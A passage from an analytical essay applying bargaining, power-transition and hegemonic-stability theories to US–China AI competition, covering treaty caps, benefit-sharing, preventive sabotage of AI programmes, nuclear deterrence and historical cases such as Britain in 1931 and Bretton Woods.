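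Chadefaux also explains why states might fail to reach such a deal. Some capabilities, such as a first nuclear weapon, do not divide neatly. A harder problem is that sources of power are often also sources of wealth. China, he writes, might not be willing to slow its economic growth just to reassure its neighbours. This problem is severe for AI, since the same chips can design weapons and run a country's businesses. Bargaining may then fail if the rising state cares less about the future than the declining one. Chadefaux suspects that the most dangerous pair would be a declining autocracy and a rising democracy, which would describe China and the United States if China were falling behind. He admits that it is hard to observe how much a state values the future, so this is little more than a guess.

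A cap on AI is meant to keep countries in the same relative positions. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses caps on the size of models or training runs, on the total computing power in data centres, and on what AI systems can do. A cap on training runs would be comparatively easy to check, but developers could still look for better algorithms. A country with more chips could speed up that search by using them to run AI systems that do research. The United States, which has far more computing power than China, might therefore keep pulling ahead under a cap that applied equally to both. A cap on total computing power would remove some of that advantage, so the United States would have more reason to oppose it.

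A more effective cap gives the leader a stronger incentive to leave. Suppose the leader gets 3 a year inside the treaty and expects 1 a year in the open race that would follow if the treaty broke down. If better technology raises its payoff from an open race to 2.5, the gap between the two payoffs falls from 2 to 0.5, and the leader will stay only if its δ is at least 0.8. This is the same threshold as for the member that declined only inside the treaty. If an open race is worth 3 or more a year, the leader will leave however patient it is.

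A permissive treaty, such as one that only requires members to report accidents and test new models, does not stop a state's decline. This does not necessarily give the state a reason to leave, since it would decline outside the treaty too and would no longer receive the warnings and test results. The risk of defection comes from rules that mainly hold back the state that is behind in AI, such as a ban on training models with another company's outputs.

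Aarne and Petrie describe a middle course they call a sovereignty guarantee, in which the leading state keeps developing AI but promises not to build anything that would undermine other states' nuclear deterrents. They expect leading states to much prefer this to a guarantee that preserves the balance of power, because it lets them keep most of the benefits of AI. Lagging states may prefer to demand a balance-of-power guarantee early, while they still have military and economic leverage. Their caution seems justified, because the promise can cover only the technologies that people foresee when they write it, and by the time a new threat appears, the lagging state may be too weak to renegotiate the terms.

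Benefit-sharing offsets the decline instead of stopping it. In the treaty example, a payment of 1.5 a year to the member that has declined only inside the treaty would lower its threshold from 0.8 back to 0.5, and a payment of 0.5 would lower it to about 0.67. The rising state may well be able to afford this out of the extra growth that AI brings, so it would probably accept sharing more readily than a cap.

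But the rising state may stop compensating the declining state once it is strong enough, which is the same commitment problem. In the war model with a drop to 0.3, the rising state can credibly promise the declining state at most 44% of the benefits in later years, because it could get the rest by fighting. Even if the declining state received everything in the first year, it would need at least 42% in every later year to prefer peace. If it received only 60% in the first year, it would need 47% in later years, more than the rising state can credibly promise.

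Early payments and transfers that are hard to reverse are therefore worth more to a declining state than a larger promise for the distant future. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a leader could share a model by installing it on other states' own secure chips, so that the leader could not take it back. The European Coal and Steel Community, founded in 1951, went further and put French and German production under a common authority. Chadefaux sees it as a way to let West Germany's economy grow without upsetting the balance with France. The authority could impose fines but could not physically enforce its decisions, so the main protection it offered was early warning.

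### Testing a stability argument

Aarne and Petrie argue that an AI agreement between two rival blocs could be stable if chips contained processors that could prove or restrict how the chips' owners use them. In their model, a bloc either complies or secretly defects. Once its rival discovers the defection, the agreement collapses and a race begins. The race may end in a catastrophe that ruins both blocs, such as a great-power war or a loss of control over AI. Otherwise, one bloc wins and becomes dominant.

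They set the value of cooperation at 1, and the value of losing the race or suffering a catastrophe at 0. If W is the value of winning, c the risk of catastrophe and w the chance that the first bloc to defect wins, neither bloc defects as long as

W(1 − c)w < 1

In the paper's main example, W is 1.5 and c is 10%, so a bloc would defect only if doing so gave it at least a 74% chance of winning. According to the paper, fast detection could keep that chance well below 74%, and close to 50% for evenly matched rivals.

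The result is sensitive to how much a bloc values winning. If winning is worth twice as much as cooperation, the threshold falls from 74% to 56%. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge this, and also that a state would probably rather lose to a human rival than suffer a catastrophe. If losing is worth 0.3 rather than 0, the threshold in their main example falls to about 68%. They also overstate the risk of catastrophe needed to rule out defection. They say that no chance of winning justifies defection once this risk exceeds 1/W, which is 67% in their example, but their own inequality gives 1 − 1/W, or 33%.

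A declining state is a more serious problem, because cooperation is worth 1 only if the agreement preserves the current balance of power. Aarne and Petrie state this assumption, but the agreements they have in mind mainly cover safety and misuse, and safety rules would not keep two economies growing at the same rate. They also say that even an agreement that solved every other risk could leave the competition for power unresolved.

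Suppose one bloc declines under the agreement, so that cooperation is worth only 0.8 of its current position. The bloc will then defect if it has at least a 59% chance of winning a race. If cooperation is worth 0.5, a 37% chance is enough. A bloc that expects even odds will stay only if cooperation is worth at least about two-thirds of its current position. A bloc far behind in AI is less likely to defect. With a 20% chance of winning, it would stay unless cooperation were worth less than 0.27. The bloc most likely to defect is therefore one that expects to decline under the agreement but is still close enough to the frontier to win a race. It also has reason to defect early, since it may soon lose that chance.

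Freezing the balance does not fully solve the problem, because the leader may then refuse to join. A leader with an 80% chance of winning can expect 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 from a race, compared with 1 from cooperation. It would sign only if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17%, or if its rival offered concessions worth more than 0.08. Aarne and Petrie suggest such concessions, which would be small at these values. Their argument works fairly well for rivals whose positions the agreement holds steady. They still have to show that members of a safety-only agreement would stay in as the ranking changed.

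### Governments are not single actors

These models all treat a state or bloc as one decision-maker with one set of interests. They also assume that everyone knows the odds, which is unlikely with AI, since developers can keep their best systems secret. Fearon points out that a state in apparent decline may fight to show it is stronger than others believe. A government might similarly break an AI cap to prove it has not fallen behind, although by the models above it would do better to comply.

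A model cannot predict which disputes will end in war, even when the conditions for war are present. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining a particular war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. Similarly, a government that met the breakdown condition for an AI treaty might still stay in it for years. The formulas are better for comparing treaty designs than for forecasting what a particular country will do.

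Domestic politics can make bargaining fail even when everyone knows the odds. Powell models a state with two factions, in which the one in power takes most of the benefits and has to give the other a minimum share. Suppose the ruling faction keeps 80% and has an even chance of staying in power if it accepts a deal, but a 90% chance if the country fights and wins. If the country has a 60% chance of winning (p = 0.6) and fighting destroys 20% of the disputed benefits (d = 0.2), the country as a whole would accept any deal worth at least 48% of those benefits. The ruling faction needs at least 71%, and the rival state will offer no more than 68%. The two states fight, although a deal would have left the country better off and power was not shifting between them.

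A government could leave an AI treaty for the same reason. A president who expected to win re-election by denouncing foreign inspectors might withdraw from a treaty that was good for the country. The companies that own the most advanced models might also press for withdrawal, because they would collect much of the profit from an AI race while the public bore most of the risk. A government may also stay in a treaty after the country would be better off outside it, if leaving would split the governing coalition or cost it an election.

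## Power-transition theory and preventive action by states being overtaken

Scholars of great-power war mostly agree that shifts in power are dangerous, but they disagree about which side starts the war. Some blame the rising state, which wants more than the existing order gives it, while others blame the declining state, which would rather fight now than be weaker later. The answer would matter to the members of an AI treaty, who need to know which of them is likely to defect.

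### The dissatisfied riser

A.F.K. Organski introduced power-transition theory in *World Politics* (1958). He argued that states become powerful mainly through industrialisation, population growth and capable government, so alliances can do little to offset another country's rise. By the time a new power industrialises, the leading state and its friends have already arranged trade, diplomacy and law to suit themselves. If the newcomer resents its share of the benefits, it will fight once it is strong enough to have a chance of winning. War therefore requires rough equality and a dissatisfied challenger. The leading state has no motive to start a war, because it gains most from the existing order. A contented state can overtake the leader peacefully, as the United States did with Britain.

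Organski and Jacek Kugler tested the theory in *The War Ledger* (1980). They measured power by gross national product and treated two countries as equal if the weaker had at least 80% of the stronger's output. They set out to explain the Franco-Prussian War, the Russo-Japanese War and the two world wars. They had 20 observations of the main contenders for leadership, each covering one pair of states over one period.

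| Balance between the two states | Observations | Observations with war |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 4 | 0 |
| Equal, neither overtaking the other | 6 | 0 |
| Equal, one overtaking the other | 10 | 5 |

War occurred only where one state was overtaking another, but half of the overtakings were peaceful. The sample is very small, and the five observations with war are not independent because they come from at most four conflicts. Organski had expected challengers to attack shortly before they caught up, but in the data they fought afterwards.

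Jack Levy raised a more basic difficulty in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987). A rising state has little reason to fight near parity because it will be stronger if it waits a few more years, while a declining state has a reason to hurry.

### The falling state that strikes first

In Robert Gilpin's *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), a dominant state uses its power to build an international order that suits it, but it cannot keep its lead forever. Wohlforth (2014) explains in *Hegemonic decline and hegemonic war revisited* that Gilpin thought dominance itself causes power to shift towards other states, which then have more to gain by challenging the order. Meanwhile, the leader spends more to defend its position and has less to spend. Gilpin thought its most tempting response was to weaken or destroy the challenger while it still had the military advantage.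 It could also raise more revenue, expand to a frontier that is cheaper to defend, or give up some of its commitments.

Levy argued that a declining state's motive for war grows with the size and certainty of the expected shift in power, and with the likelihood that its rival will later attack or make harsh demands. To choose war, the state must also believe that it can win now with tolerable losses. Levy distinguished this preventive motive from a pre-emptive one, in which a state strikes because it thinks it is about to be attacked. He did not think that decline led to war by itself, and many states with a preventive motive never act on it.

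Dale Copeland argued in *The Origins of Major War* (2000) that declining states are mainly responsible for major wars. In his account, the typical attacker has a stronger army than its rival but a smaller economy, population or territory. Its leaders expect the rival to turn those resources into arms eventually, and they can find no reform or alliance that would prevent it. They take a harder line in crises, and they go to war if they expect the decline to be deep and unavoidable. When there are only two great powers, a declining state may attack even if it is no stronger than its rival, but when there are several, it will attack only if it is much stronger than each of the others, since it may end up fighting all of them.

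Copeland focuses on the world wars and the crises of the early Cold War, but also covers earlier wars from Athens and Sparta to Napoleon. He argues that Germany started both world wars because it feared Russia's growth. The Cold War crises are a useful check because they did not end in war. Most of his other cases ended in war, so they cannot be used to estimate how often declining powers stay at peace.

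Scholars have used the First World War as evidence for both theories. Organski and Kugler emphasized that Germany had overtaken Britain. Copeland emphasized that Germany expected to fall behind Russia, which had more than twice its population and was rearming. The theory that fits depends on which rival they compare Germany with. The United States could be in a similar position today. It leads in computing power but trails China in electricity, so an American president could be confident or alarmed, depending on which measure advisers emphasize.

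### Most falling powers cut back

*Graceful Decline?* (2011), by Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent, identifies 18 cases since 1870 in which a great power dropped in the ranking of great powers by output and stayed down for at least five years, whether or not it went to war. In at least 11 of these, and perhaps as many as 15, the falling state retrenched: it cut military spending, shed commitments, and relied more on allies or came to terms with rivals. States that fell further tended to retrench more. Six of the 15 later regained their former rank, and none of the three that failed to retrench did. Three cases are too few to show that retrenchment caused the recoveries, and healthier states may find it easier to cut back in time.

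This evidence counts against the idea that falling powers usually respond with aggression. It does not refute the bargaining model. In that model, a state fights only if its chances of winning are about to drop sharply, and losing a place in the output ranking seldom causes such a drop. The sample also has no case comparable to a rival growing at 18% a year.

In *The Peril of Peaking Powers* (2023), Michael Beckley examined an earlier stage of decline, when a great power's rapid growth gives way to a long slowdown. His cases from the past 150 years include Russia around 1900 and Japan between the world wars. These powers tended to become more repressive at home and more aggressive abroad as they looked for markets and raw materials, although the aggression ranged from protected trade to conquest. MacDonald and Parent could easily miss such a state because it may not have lost rank yet. In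 AI, the closest match would be a country that borrowed heavily to build data centres and whose growth then stalled.

The retrenchment argument suggests that a declining state will drop its most expensive commitments, which may not include its treaties. An AI agreement that limits training runs costs little to belong to and holds back stronger rivals, so a retrenching state should want to keep it. The state might still stop paying for inspections or refuse to help punish violators. MacDonald and Parent did not study treaty withdrawals, so this is an inference from how declining states treated their armies and alliances.

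A declining state may also give up its rights by agreement. In 1850, Britain and the United States promised each other that neither would take exclusive control of a canal across Central America. By 1901 the United States, the rising state, had a much larger economy than Britain and was pressing to end this shared arrangement so that it could have its own canal. Britain agreed in the Hay–Pauncefote Treaty to let it build and control one, provided that ships of all nations could use it on equal terms.

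The theories make different predictions about AI and a conflict between the United States and China.

| Account | If AI widens the American lead | If China overtakes the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Organski and Kugler | War becomes less likely as the two grow more unequal. | China may attack if it is dissatisfied. |
| Copeland | China may attack if it expects a deep decline and its forces are still nearly a match for America's. | The United States may attack while its forces are still at least a match for China's. |
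| MacDonald and Parent | China probably cuts its commitments. | The United States probably cuts its commitments. |

Where China and the United States now stand on Organski and Kugler's measure depends on how their output is compared. At market exchange rates, China's output is about two-thirds of America's, below their 80% threshold, but after adjusting for local prices it is larger than America's.

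### Sabotaging a bid for AI dominance

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang make the best-known argument that a state would use force to avoid being overtaken in AI in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that a state is in danger if a rival is about to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, because the rival may lose control of it or use it to dominate everyone else. They therefore expect the threatened state to sabotage the project. It could begin by covertly spoiling training runs, then move on to open cyberattacks and finally bomb data centres.

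If every government expects this response, none should bid for dominance. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They say it describes incentives that states already have, and deny advocating attacks.

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), breaks the argument into three claims that can be checked separately. China must expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. It must be willing to sabotage the American project to prevent this, and the United States must then back down rather than risk a world war. Deterrence fails if any of these claims is false. For example, China might retrench, or the United States might repair the damage and continue.

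In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) take the danger of preventive war seriously but doubt that it is likely. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not stop a large programme, and both leading countries have nuclear weapons. Yet the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and a government might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Leaders also seem less likely to dismiss superintelligence now that the White House has a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with Beijing.

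Three RAND analysts responded to MAIM within weeks in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). Mazarr later restated their objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, that intelligence about the other side's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and that there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. Each government would also study the other's laboratories for signs of a breakthrough and could easily misread what it saw.

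Mazarr also expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, and in some fields long before others. This would remove much of the motive for a sudden attack, since no single advance would decide the contest. But this is a forecast, and slow progress is hard to guarantee when AI systems help build their successors. A gradual decline could also lead a state to leave a treaty, even if it never gave the state a reason to attack.

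### When a preventive attack is likely

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, analysed three scenarios for RAND. They judged war unlikely, though more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. They based these judgements on reasoning through a framework, not on measured frequencies. Another version of the assessment, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, has the same finding.

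Their framework, which Clark (2025) quotes in *Import AI 430*, has four variables: the expected shift in power (its size, speed and duration), how well an attack would work, how much the attacker would lose, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway. The last includes the fear that a stronger rival will make extreme demands without going to war. The danger is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages quickly, and the first country to build it to keep its lead.

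These variables closely match Levy's conditions, and the finding about monopolies fits Copeland's theory. The only state with AGI is at the height of its power and will lose some of that power as soon as a rival catches up. It would also know from experience what AGI can do, and might have better cyberweapons than its target. A state trying to prevent a monopoly would have to act earlier, on weaker evidence and probably with weaker tools.

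Some historical evidence supports both parts of the finding. The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union to keep it, although some Americans urged it to. Israel, the only state in its region with nuclear weapons, bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981. The attack destroyed one building and Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so the harm and risk were far lower than in a war with a superpower.

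Beliefs probably matter more than the technology. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes a crisis exercise in which participants' views of the first-mover advantage affected how seriously they considered measures that could destabilise relations with China. Those most worried about falling behind wanted to counter Chinese progress or speed up American work, while those most worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing.

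RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, which draws on past power shifts and nuclear proliferation, suggests that uncertainty about what AGI will do may strengthen the pressure on leaders to act. But leaders may also hesitate to take great risks when they cannot tell how large or near the danger is.

### Whether AI could overcome nuclear deterrence

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) sets two conditions for a decisive strategic advantage over a nuclear power. Military capability must improve in a sudden leap, because otherwise rivals would keep up or interfere in time, and the new system must undermine nuclear deterrence by preventing retaliation. The paper argues that people who want to race for superintelligence assume it would meet these conditions, and that this assumption gives a rival good reason to attack first. It does not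 claim that the assumption is correct.

A rival might reason that a limited attack on data centres would not lead to nuclear war. According to Katzke and Futerman, the racing state can avoid the risk of such an attack only if its rivals do not understand the stakes, it keeps the project secret, or its rivals think they can win the race themselves. The last condition fits a close race, in which nobody yet expects to be overtaken for good. Katzke and Futerman conclude that both sides would do better with a verified agreement not to build the technology.

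Fearon, whose bargaining model the previous section described, doubts that AI will meet the nuclear condition. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that a disarming attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons almost at once. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could test beforehand, and the target could deploy more decoys. Even a perfect missile shield would not be enough, because a desperate state could smuggle small bombs into the attacker's cities.

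Nuclear weapons also weaken the link between wealth and conquest. North Korea has 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, yet neither China nor the United States can safely invade it. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can beat a richer opponent. Sam Winter-Levy similarly called such contests a "balance of nerves" in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez.

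Fearon's argument is persuasive about invasion, and it removes much of the motive for preventive war. A declining nuclear power can expect to survive even if its rival becomes several times richer. Japan and Germany, which have no nuclear weapons, would have to trust an ally to protect them with its own. But nuclear weapons would not protect a declining power's export markets, its income or its votes in an AI organisation, so it could still have reasons to cheat or withdraw.

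Leaders may also disagree with Fearon. Karl Mueller stresses in the same volume that stability depends on what decision-makers believe, so fear of a disarming attack could prompt preventive action even if such an attack were technically impossible. A state that believes its deterrent is weakening might also raise the risk of war without intending to. Rendall and colleagues warn that weaker states that are losing ground could be drawn to automating nuclear launch decisions, which would make accidental war more likely.

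### Sabotage inside a treaty

Sabotage could help enforce an AI treaty if it hit only violators. Suppose a treaty caps training runs and one member finds another training a forbidden model in an undeclared data centre. Malware that ruined the run would restore the cap, but using it on a declared data centre that obeyed the rules would be a form of defection. Whether sabotage counts as enforcement depends on whether the target broke a rule that both sides had accepted, and the saboteur may be the only one who has seen the evidence.

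Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that AI treaties would hold without a threat of force, and they see the threat of sabotage as leverage for obtaining inspections and joint off-switches. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats mutual threats of sabotage as a form of AI governance in its own right, one that could arise without a treaty. This arrangement would be stable only if each side could see and disrupt what the other was doing. Governments could still build dangerous systems, but each would have reason to avoid provocative projects.

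The treaty example in the previous section illustrates how much selective enforcement matters. A member that had declined only inside the treaty gained 2 by cheating, and it complied only if its discount factor was at least 0.8. If it expected sabotage to destroy half of that gain, the threshold would fall to 0.67. But if rivals also sabotaged members that complied, reducing their payoff by 0.5 a year, compliance would be worth 1 a year, the same as a collapsed treaty. The member would then cheat however patient it was.

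Iran's nuclear programme shows how a treaty member may respond to sabotage. Around 2009 and 2010, the Stuxnet malware, which most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand centrifuges at a plant that international inspectors were monitoring. Iran replaced the machines, stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept admitting inspectors. Iran suspended cooperation with the inspectors after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. A government can carry on after a covert attack as if little had happened, which is politically difficult after a bombing. But the attackers were far stronger than Iran, and a declining state that sabotaged a superpower could expect much harsher retaliation.

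Covert sabotage is also a flawed way to enforce an agreement, because a government that blames a software fault for its failed training run will not learn that cheating brings punishment. Mueller notes that the victim cannot deter attacks by threatening retaliation if it does not know who carried them out.

Inspections also conflict with protection against sabotage. Inspectors need to know where the data centres are, but a member that fears attack does not want its rivals to know. Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres to make preventive attacks less attractive, and Mazarr would also hide some of them. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, similarly want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient instead of relying on winning the race or restricting rivals. Hardening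 and spare capacity are compatible with a treaty, but secret sites would make compliance almost impossible to verify.

Better defences could also make sabotage more dangerous. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) think threats of sabotage could slow both sides down, but warn that improved security might rule out covert attacks. Missile strikes would then be the only threat left, and a state being overtaken would have to choose between accepting its decline and risking a major war.

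Sabotage could mainly give a falling state more time. In the American-lead scenario from earlier, all other countries' combined share of world output halves in about 12 years. If sabotage deprived the United States of one year of its extra growth, the halving would take about 13. The delay might matter more to laboratories that are only months behind, but they progress partly by copying the leader, so stopping its work would slow them too.

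Organski and Kugler found that the losers of major wars typically returned to their earlier growth path within 15 to 20 years. A damaged AI programme would probably recover faster, because its engineers and algorithms would survive the loss of a data centre. A state that sabotaged a rival's programme would therefore have to strike repeatedly, or use the delay to catch up.

Sabotage is even less attractive in a jointly owned AI project, where an owner with a 20% stake would bear about a fifth of the damage. Sabotage would make sense only if the owner expected to lose its share anyway, or feared what the other owners would do with the system.

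A declining state may gain more by threatening sabotage than by carrying it out. It could offer to leave a rival's data centres alone in return for inspections, access to models or a share of the proceeds. Its bargaining position would weaken as the rival's defences improved, so it would have to make the deal early, while it could still do serious damage.

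## Hegemonic stability theory and leading states that stop upholding the rules

A declining leader can also ruin an international arrangement if it stops supporting it. Hegemonic stability theory, introduced in the first section, grew out of this worry in the 1970s, soon after the Bretton Woods monetary system collapsed. Many people took the collapse as the beginning of the end of American dominance. Cohen (2008), in *International Political Economy*, credits the theory mainly to the economist Charles Kindleberger, but also to the political scientists Robert Gilpin and Stephen Krasner.

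Kindleberger blamed the severity of the Great Depression on a lack of leadership in *The World in Depression* (1973). Some country had to keep its market open to unwanted goods, continue lending during the slump and rescue banks in a panic. Britain could no longer do this, and the United States was unwilling to. He wrote that the world economy needed a stabiliser, and only "one stabilizer" (quoted in Stone, Slantchev and London, *Choosing How to Cooperate*, 2008).

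Krasner's *State Power and the Structure of International Trade* (1976) put more weight on self-interest. A large, advanced economy gains income from open trade, and it grows faster as long as it keeps its technological lead. It also gains power over its partners, because trade is a small part of its economy and it would suffer less than they would if trade stopped. It can therefore threaten to close its market or offer access as a reward. Once its lead shrinks, openness mainly helps foreign competitors learn its methods. Gilpin likewise saw the order as built to suit the dominant state.

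*Trump, American hegemony and the future of the liberal international order* (Stokes, 2018) distinguishes three kinds of leader. A benign leader bears the cost of leadership for the general good, and a coercive one makes others pay. A structurally advantaged leader gets back more than it spends without coercing others, as the United States does by issuing the world's main reserve currency. Decline would probably affect them differently. A coercive leader loses the strength to make others pay, but a state whose currency is still widely used may go on profiting for decades after its share of world output starts to fall.

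### When paying alone stops making sense

The theory treats an open regime as a public good, meaning that it is impractical to exclude anyone and one state's use leaves no less for the others. Each state is therefore tempted to leave the work of maintaining it to others. A large state has the most reason to contribute anyway because it gets more of the benefit, as Keohane explains in *The demand for international regimes* (1982), drawing on the economist Mancur Olson.

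Let B be the regime's total yearly benefit, C its yearly cost and s the leader's share of the benefit. The leader gains by paying the whole cost itself if

sB > C, or equivalently s > C / B

If the regime is worth 100 and costs 20, paying for it alone is worthwhile only for a state that receives more than 20% of the benefit. In the first section's hypothetical, a state's share of world output fell from 30% to 18% in ten years. We assume that each state benefits in proportion to its output and that the total benefit grows in line with world output, which more than doubles over the decade.

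| | At the start | After ten years, if the cost stays fixed | After ten years, if the cost grows with world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total benefit | 100 | 222 | 222 |
| Leader's benefit | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| Cost | 20 | 20 | 44 |
| Leader's net gain from paying alone | 10 | 20 | −4 |

If the cost grows with world output, the leader stops paying, although the regime would still be worth 178 more to the members as a whole than it costs. If the cost stays fixed, the leader has more reason to pay than before, and its share could fall to about 9% before it would lose by paying alone. A falling share therefore ends the leader's support only if the regime also becomes more expensive to run as the world economy grows, which will be true of only some regimes.

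A leader that cares about its rank might still stop paying in the fixed-cost case, because it gains 20 while the others gain 182 and pay nothing. Keohane notes in *After Hegemony* (1984) that governments sometimes resist cooperation that benefits everyone because others would gain more.

### Regimes without a dominant state

A small group of states may share the cost of a regime when the leader will no longer pay for it alone. In the example with growing costs, suppose that a second state has 12% of world output. It gains about 27 from the regime and the leader gains 40, for a combined benefit of 67 against a cost of 44. If they divide the cost in proportion to their benefits, the leader pays about 27 and its partner about 18, so each gains more than it pays. The partner had no reason to contribute while the leader was paying for everything, but now the regime would fail without its contribution.

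Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, used similar reasoning to argue that a leader's decline can leave the whole group better off. The arrangement is more fragile if there are several possible partners. With three states at 12%, any one of them would be enough, so each could wait for another to volunteer. Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, agreed that cooperation can survive the leader's decline, but they thought Snidal's defence of this claim was ill-founded and supported it with a different model.

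In Stone and colleagues' model, an indefinitely repeated game, the largest state decides which countries to ask for contributions and how much to demand, and those countries then choose whether to comply. A very large leader builds institutions and forms a small coalition of heavy contributors, while a smaller leader gathers more countries that each contribute less, so participation generally rises as the leader weakens. If AI followed this pattern, American decline would lead to agreements with more members and lighter obligations. That might suit incident reporting, but it would work poorly for a cap on dangerous training runs, which does little good unless it is strict.

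*From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony* argues that a group of great powers took over the leading role from the United States in the mid-1970s.

Keohane responded to hegemonic stability theory by arguing that regimes are easier to maintain than to create. Governments that already meet regularly know more about one another's intentions, and they can make new agreements without starting from nothing. They have already put in the effort to build the regime, so they may keep it even if none of them would now design it the same way. A government that breaks one rule must also expect problems on other issues. In Keohane's example, a country that restricts imports of nuts and bolts may find it harder to open foreign markets for its semiconductors.

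He expected regimes to weaken only long after their leader had declined. His argument also relied on the unusually dense contacts among officials in the trade and monetary regimes after 1945. The AI dialogue between Washington and Beijing has no comparable contacts, so it would probably weaken much sooner if one side lost interest.

### Britain in 1931 and 1932

*Hegemonic Stability Theories of the International Monetary System* (1987) summarises how the theory's supporters explain monetary history. They argue that the gold standard lasted because Britain dominated the nineteenth-century economy, that the system between the wars was unstable because no country was dominant, and that Bretton Woods lasted until 1971 because of American power. Krasner's figures in the table show how far each leader had declined. Each figure is the leader's value divided by that of the strongest other country.

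| State and year | Share of world trade | Income per head |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1880 | 2.22 | 1.30 |
| Britain, 1913 | 1.20 | 0.92 |
| Britain, 1928 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| United States, around 1960 | 2.15 | 2.05 |
| United States, around 1972 | 1.18 | 1.31 |

Britain stopped exchanging pounds for gold on September 21, 1931, after a banking crisis that started in Austria in May spread through Germany to London. Kindleberger recalled in *The 1930s and the 1980s* (1988) that no international lender of last resort existed to stop it. The Bank for International Settlements was too new and too small, the Bank of England considered Britain too weak to lend more to Central Europe, and the United States and France had not yet accepted any international responsibility. Britain also raised tariffs in 1931, and at the Ottawa Conference of 1932 it gave up free trade for a system that favoured imports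 from its empire. Kindleberger wrote that Britain had "turned away from a leading world role" (quoted in Kirkus Reviews, 1973).

The timing of Britain's retreat fits awkwardly with a theory based on decline. Britain's lead in trade had shrunk to 20% by 1913 and disappeared by 1928, yet it returned to the gold standard in 1925 and stayed on it for six years. Gilpin (1987), in *The Political Economy of International Relations*, treats the years from 1914 to 1944 as an interregnum between British and American leadership. Krasner explains the delay by arguing that free trade had strengthened exporters and the banks of the City of London while weakening the farmers who would have wanted protection. Investors insisted on the pre-war value of the pound because it protected their wealth, although it depressed the rest of the economy, and it took a severe crisis to overcome them.

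The obvious rival explanation for Britain's departure from gold is the Depression. Uruguay left gold in 1929, the United States in 1933 and France in 1936. The United States was by then the largest economy in the world, so a country did not have to be in decline to leave. The United States had also raised tariffs in 1930, before Britain did. More than a fifth of insured British workers were unemployed in 1931, and the high interest rates needed to defend the pound made unemployment worse. British decline explains fairly well why London could not rescue Vienna and Berlin, but it is less useful for explaining why Britain left gold.

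Leaving the gold standard was also easy because it rested on national laws rather than a treaty. Parliament suspended Britain's law in a day. Countries that coordinate their AI rules only through parallel national laws could abandon them just as fast.

### The United States in 1971

Under Bretton Woods, other countries fixed their currencies to the dollar, and the United States promised to exchange foreign governments' dollars for gold at $35 an ounce. President Richard Nixon suspended that promise on August 15, 1971, a step known as closing the gold window. He also put a 10% surcharge on imports. Keohane points out that the United States had for some years followed rules that limited its freedom of action before it broke them.

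The American lead had narrowed sharply since 1960, as the theory requires, but the United States was still ahead of every other country on both of Krasner's measures. The surcharge looks like the act of a strong state. It lasted four months, until the main trading partners agreed to raise the value of their currencies against the dollar, which moved part of the cost of adjustment onto Europe and Japan. A country that depended more on trade could hardly have made the threat. The episode fits Stokes's coercive leader better than an exhausted benign one.

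Bretton Woods also had a design flaw that would have caused trouble even for a leading state that was not in decline. Growing world trade needed more dollars, but American gold reserves did not grow with it. By 1971 foreign governments held several times as many dollars as the United States could redeem for gold. Domestic politics also mattered. Spending on the Vietnam War had pushed up inflation, and Nixon wanted lower unemployment before the 1972 election, which was hard to achieve while defending the dollar.

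Fixed exchange rates were gone by 1973, but the rest of the system survived. Trade kept growing faster than world output, and *Hegemonic stability theory* (1989) judged that the international economy had performed well despite slower growth and unstable oil prices and exchange rates. Krasner had already conceded that American openness continued during American decline, and that the whole historical pattern was "out of phase" with his theory. The outcome supports Keohane, although fixed exchange rates, the most demanding rule, did not survive. In AI, a leader might similarly drop a binding limit on its own laboratories but keep meeting with the other members.

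### The blockade of the Appellate Body

The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes, should have seven members and needs three to hear a case. Because appointments require consensus, any government can block them. The Obama administration refused to reappoint a South Korean member in 2016, and the Trump administration blocked every appointment from 2017. By December 2019 the body had too few members to hear cases. The Biden administration continued the blockade, as Heinkelmann-Wild notes in *Die Abkehr von Hegemonialmächten aus „ihren“ Ordnungen*, and Trump kept it up in his second term.

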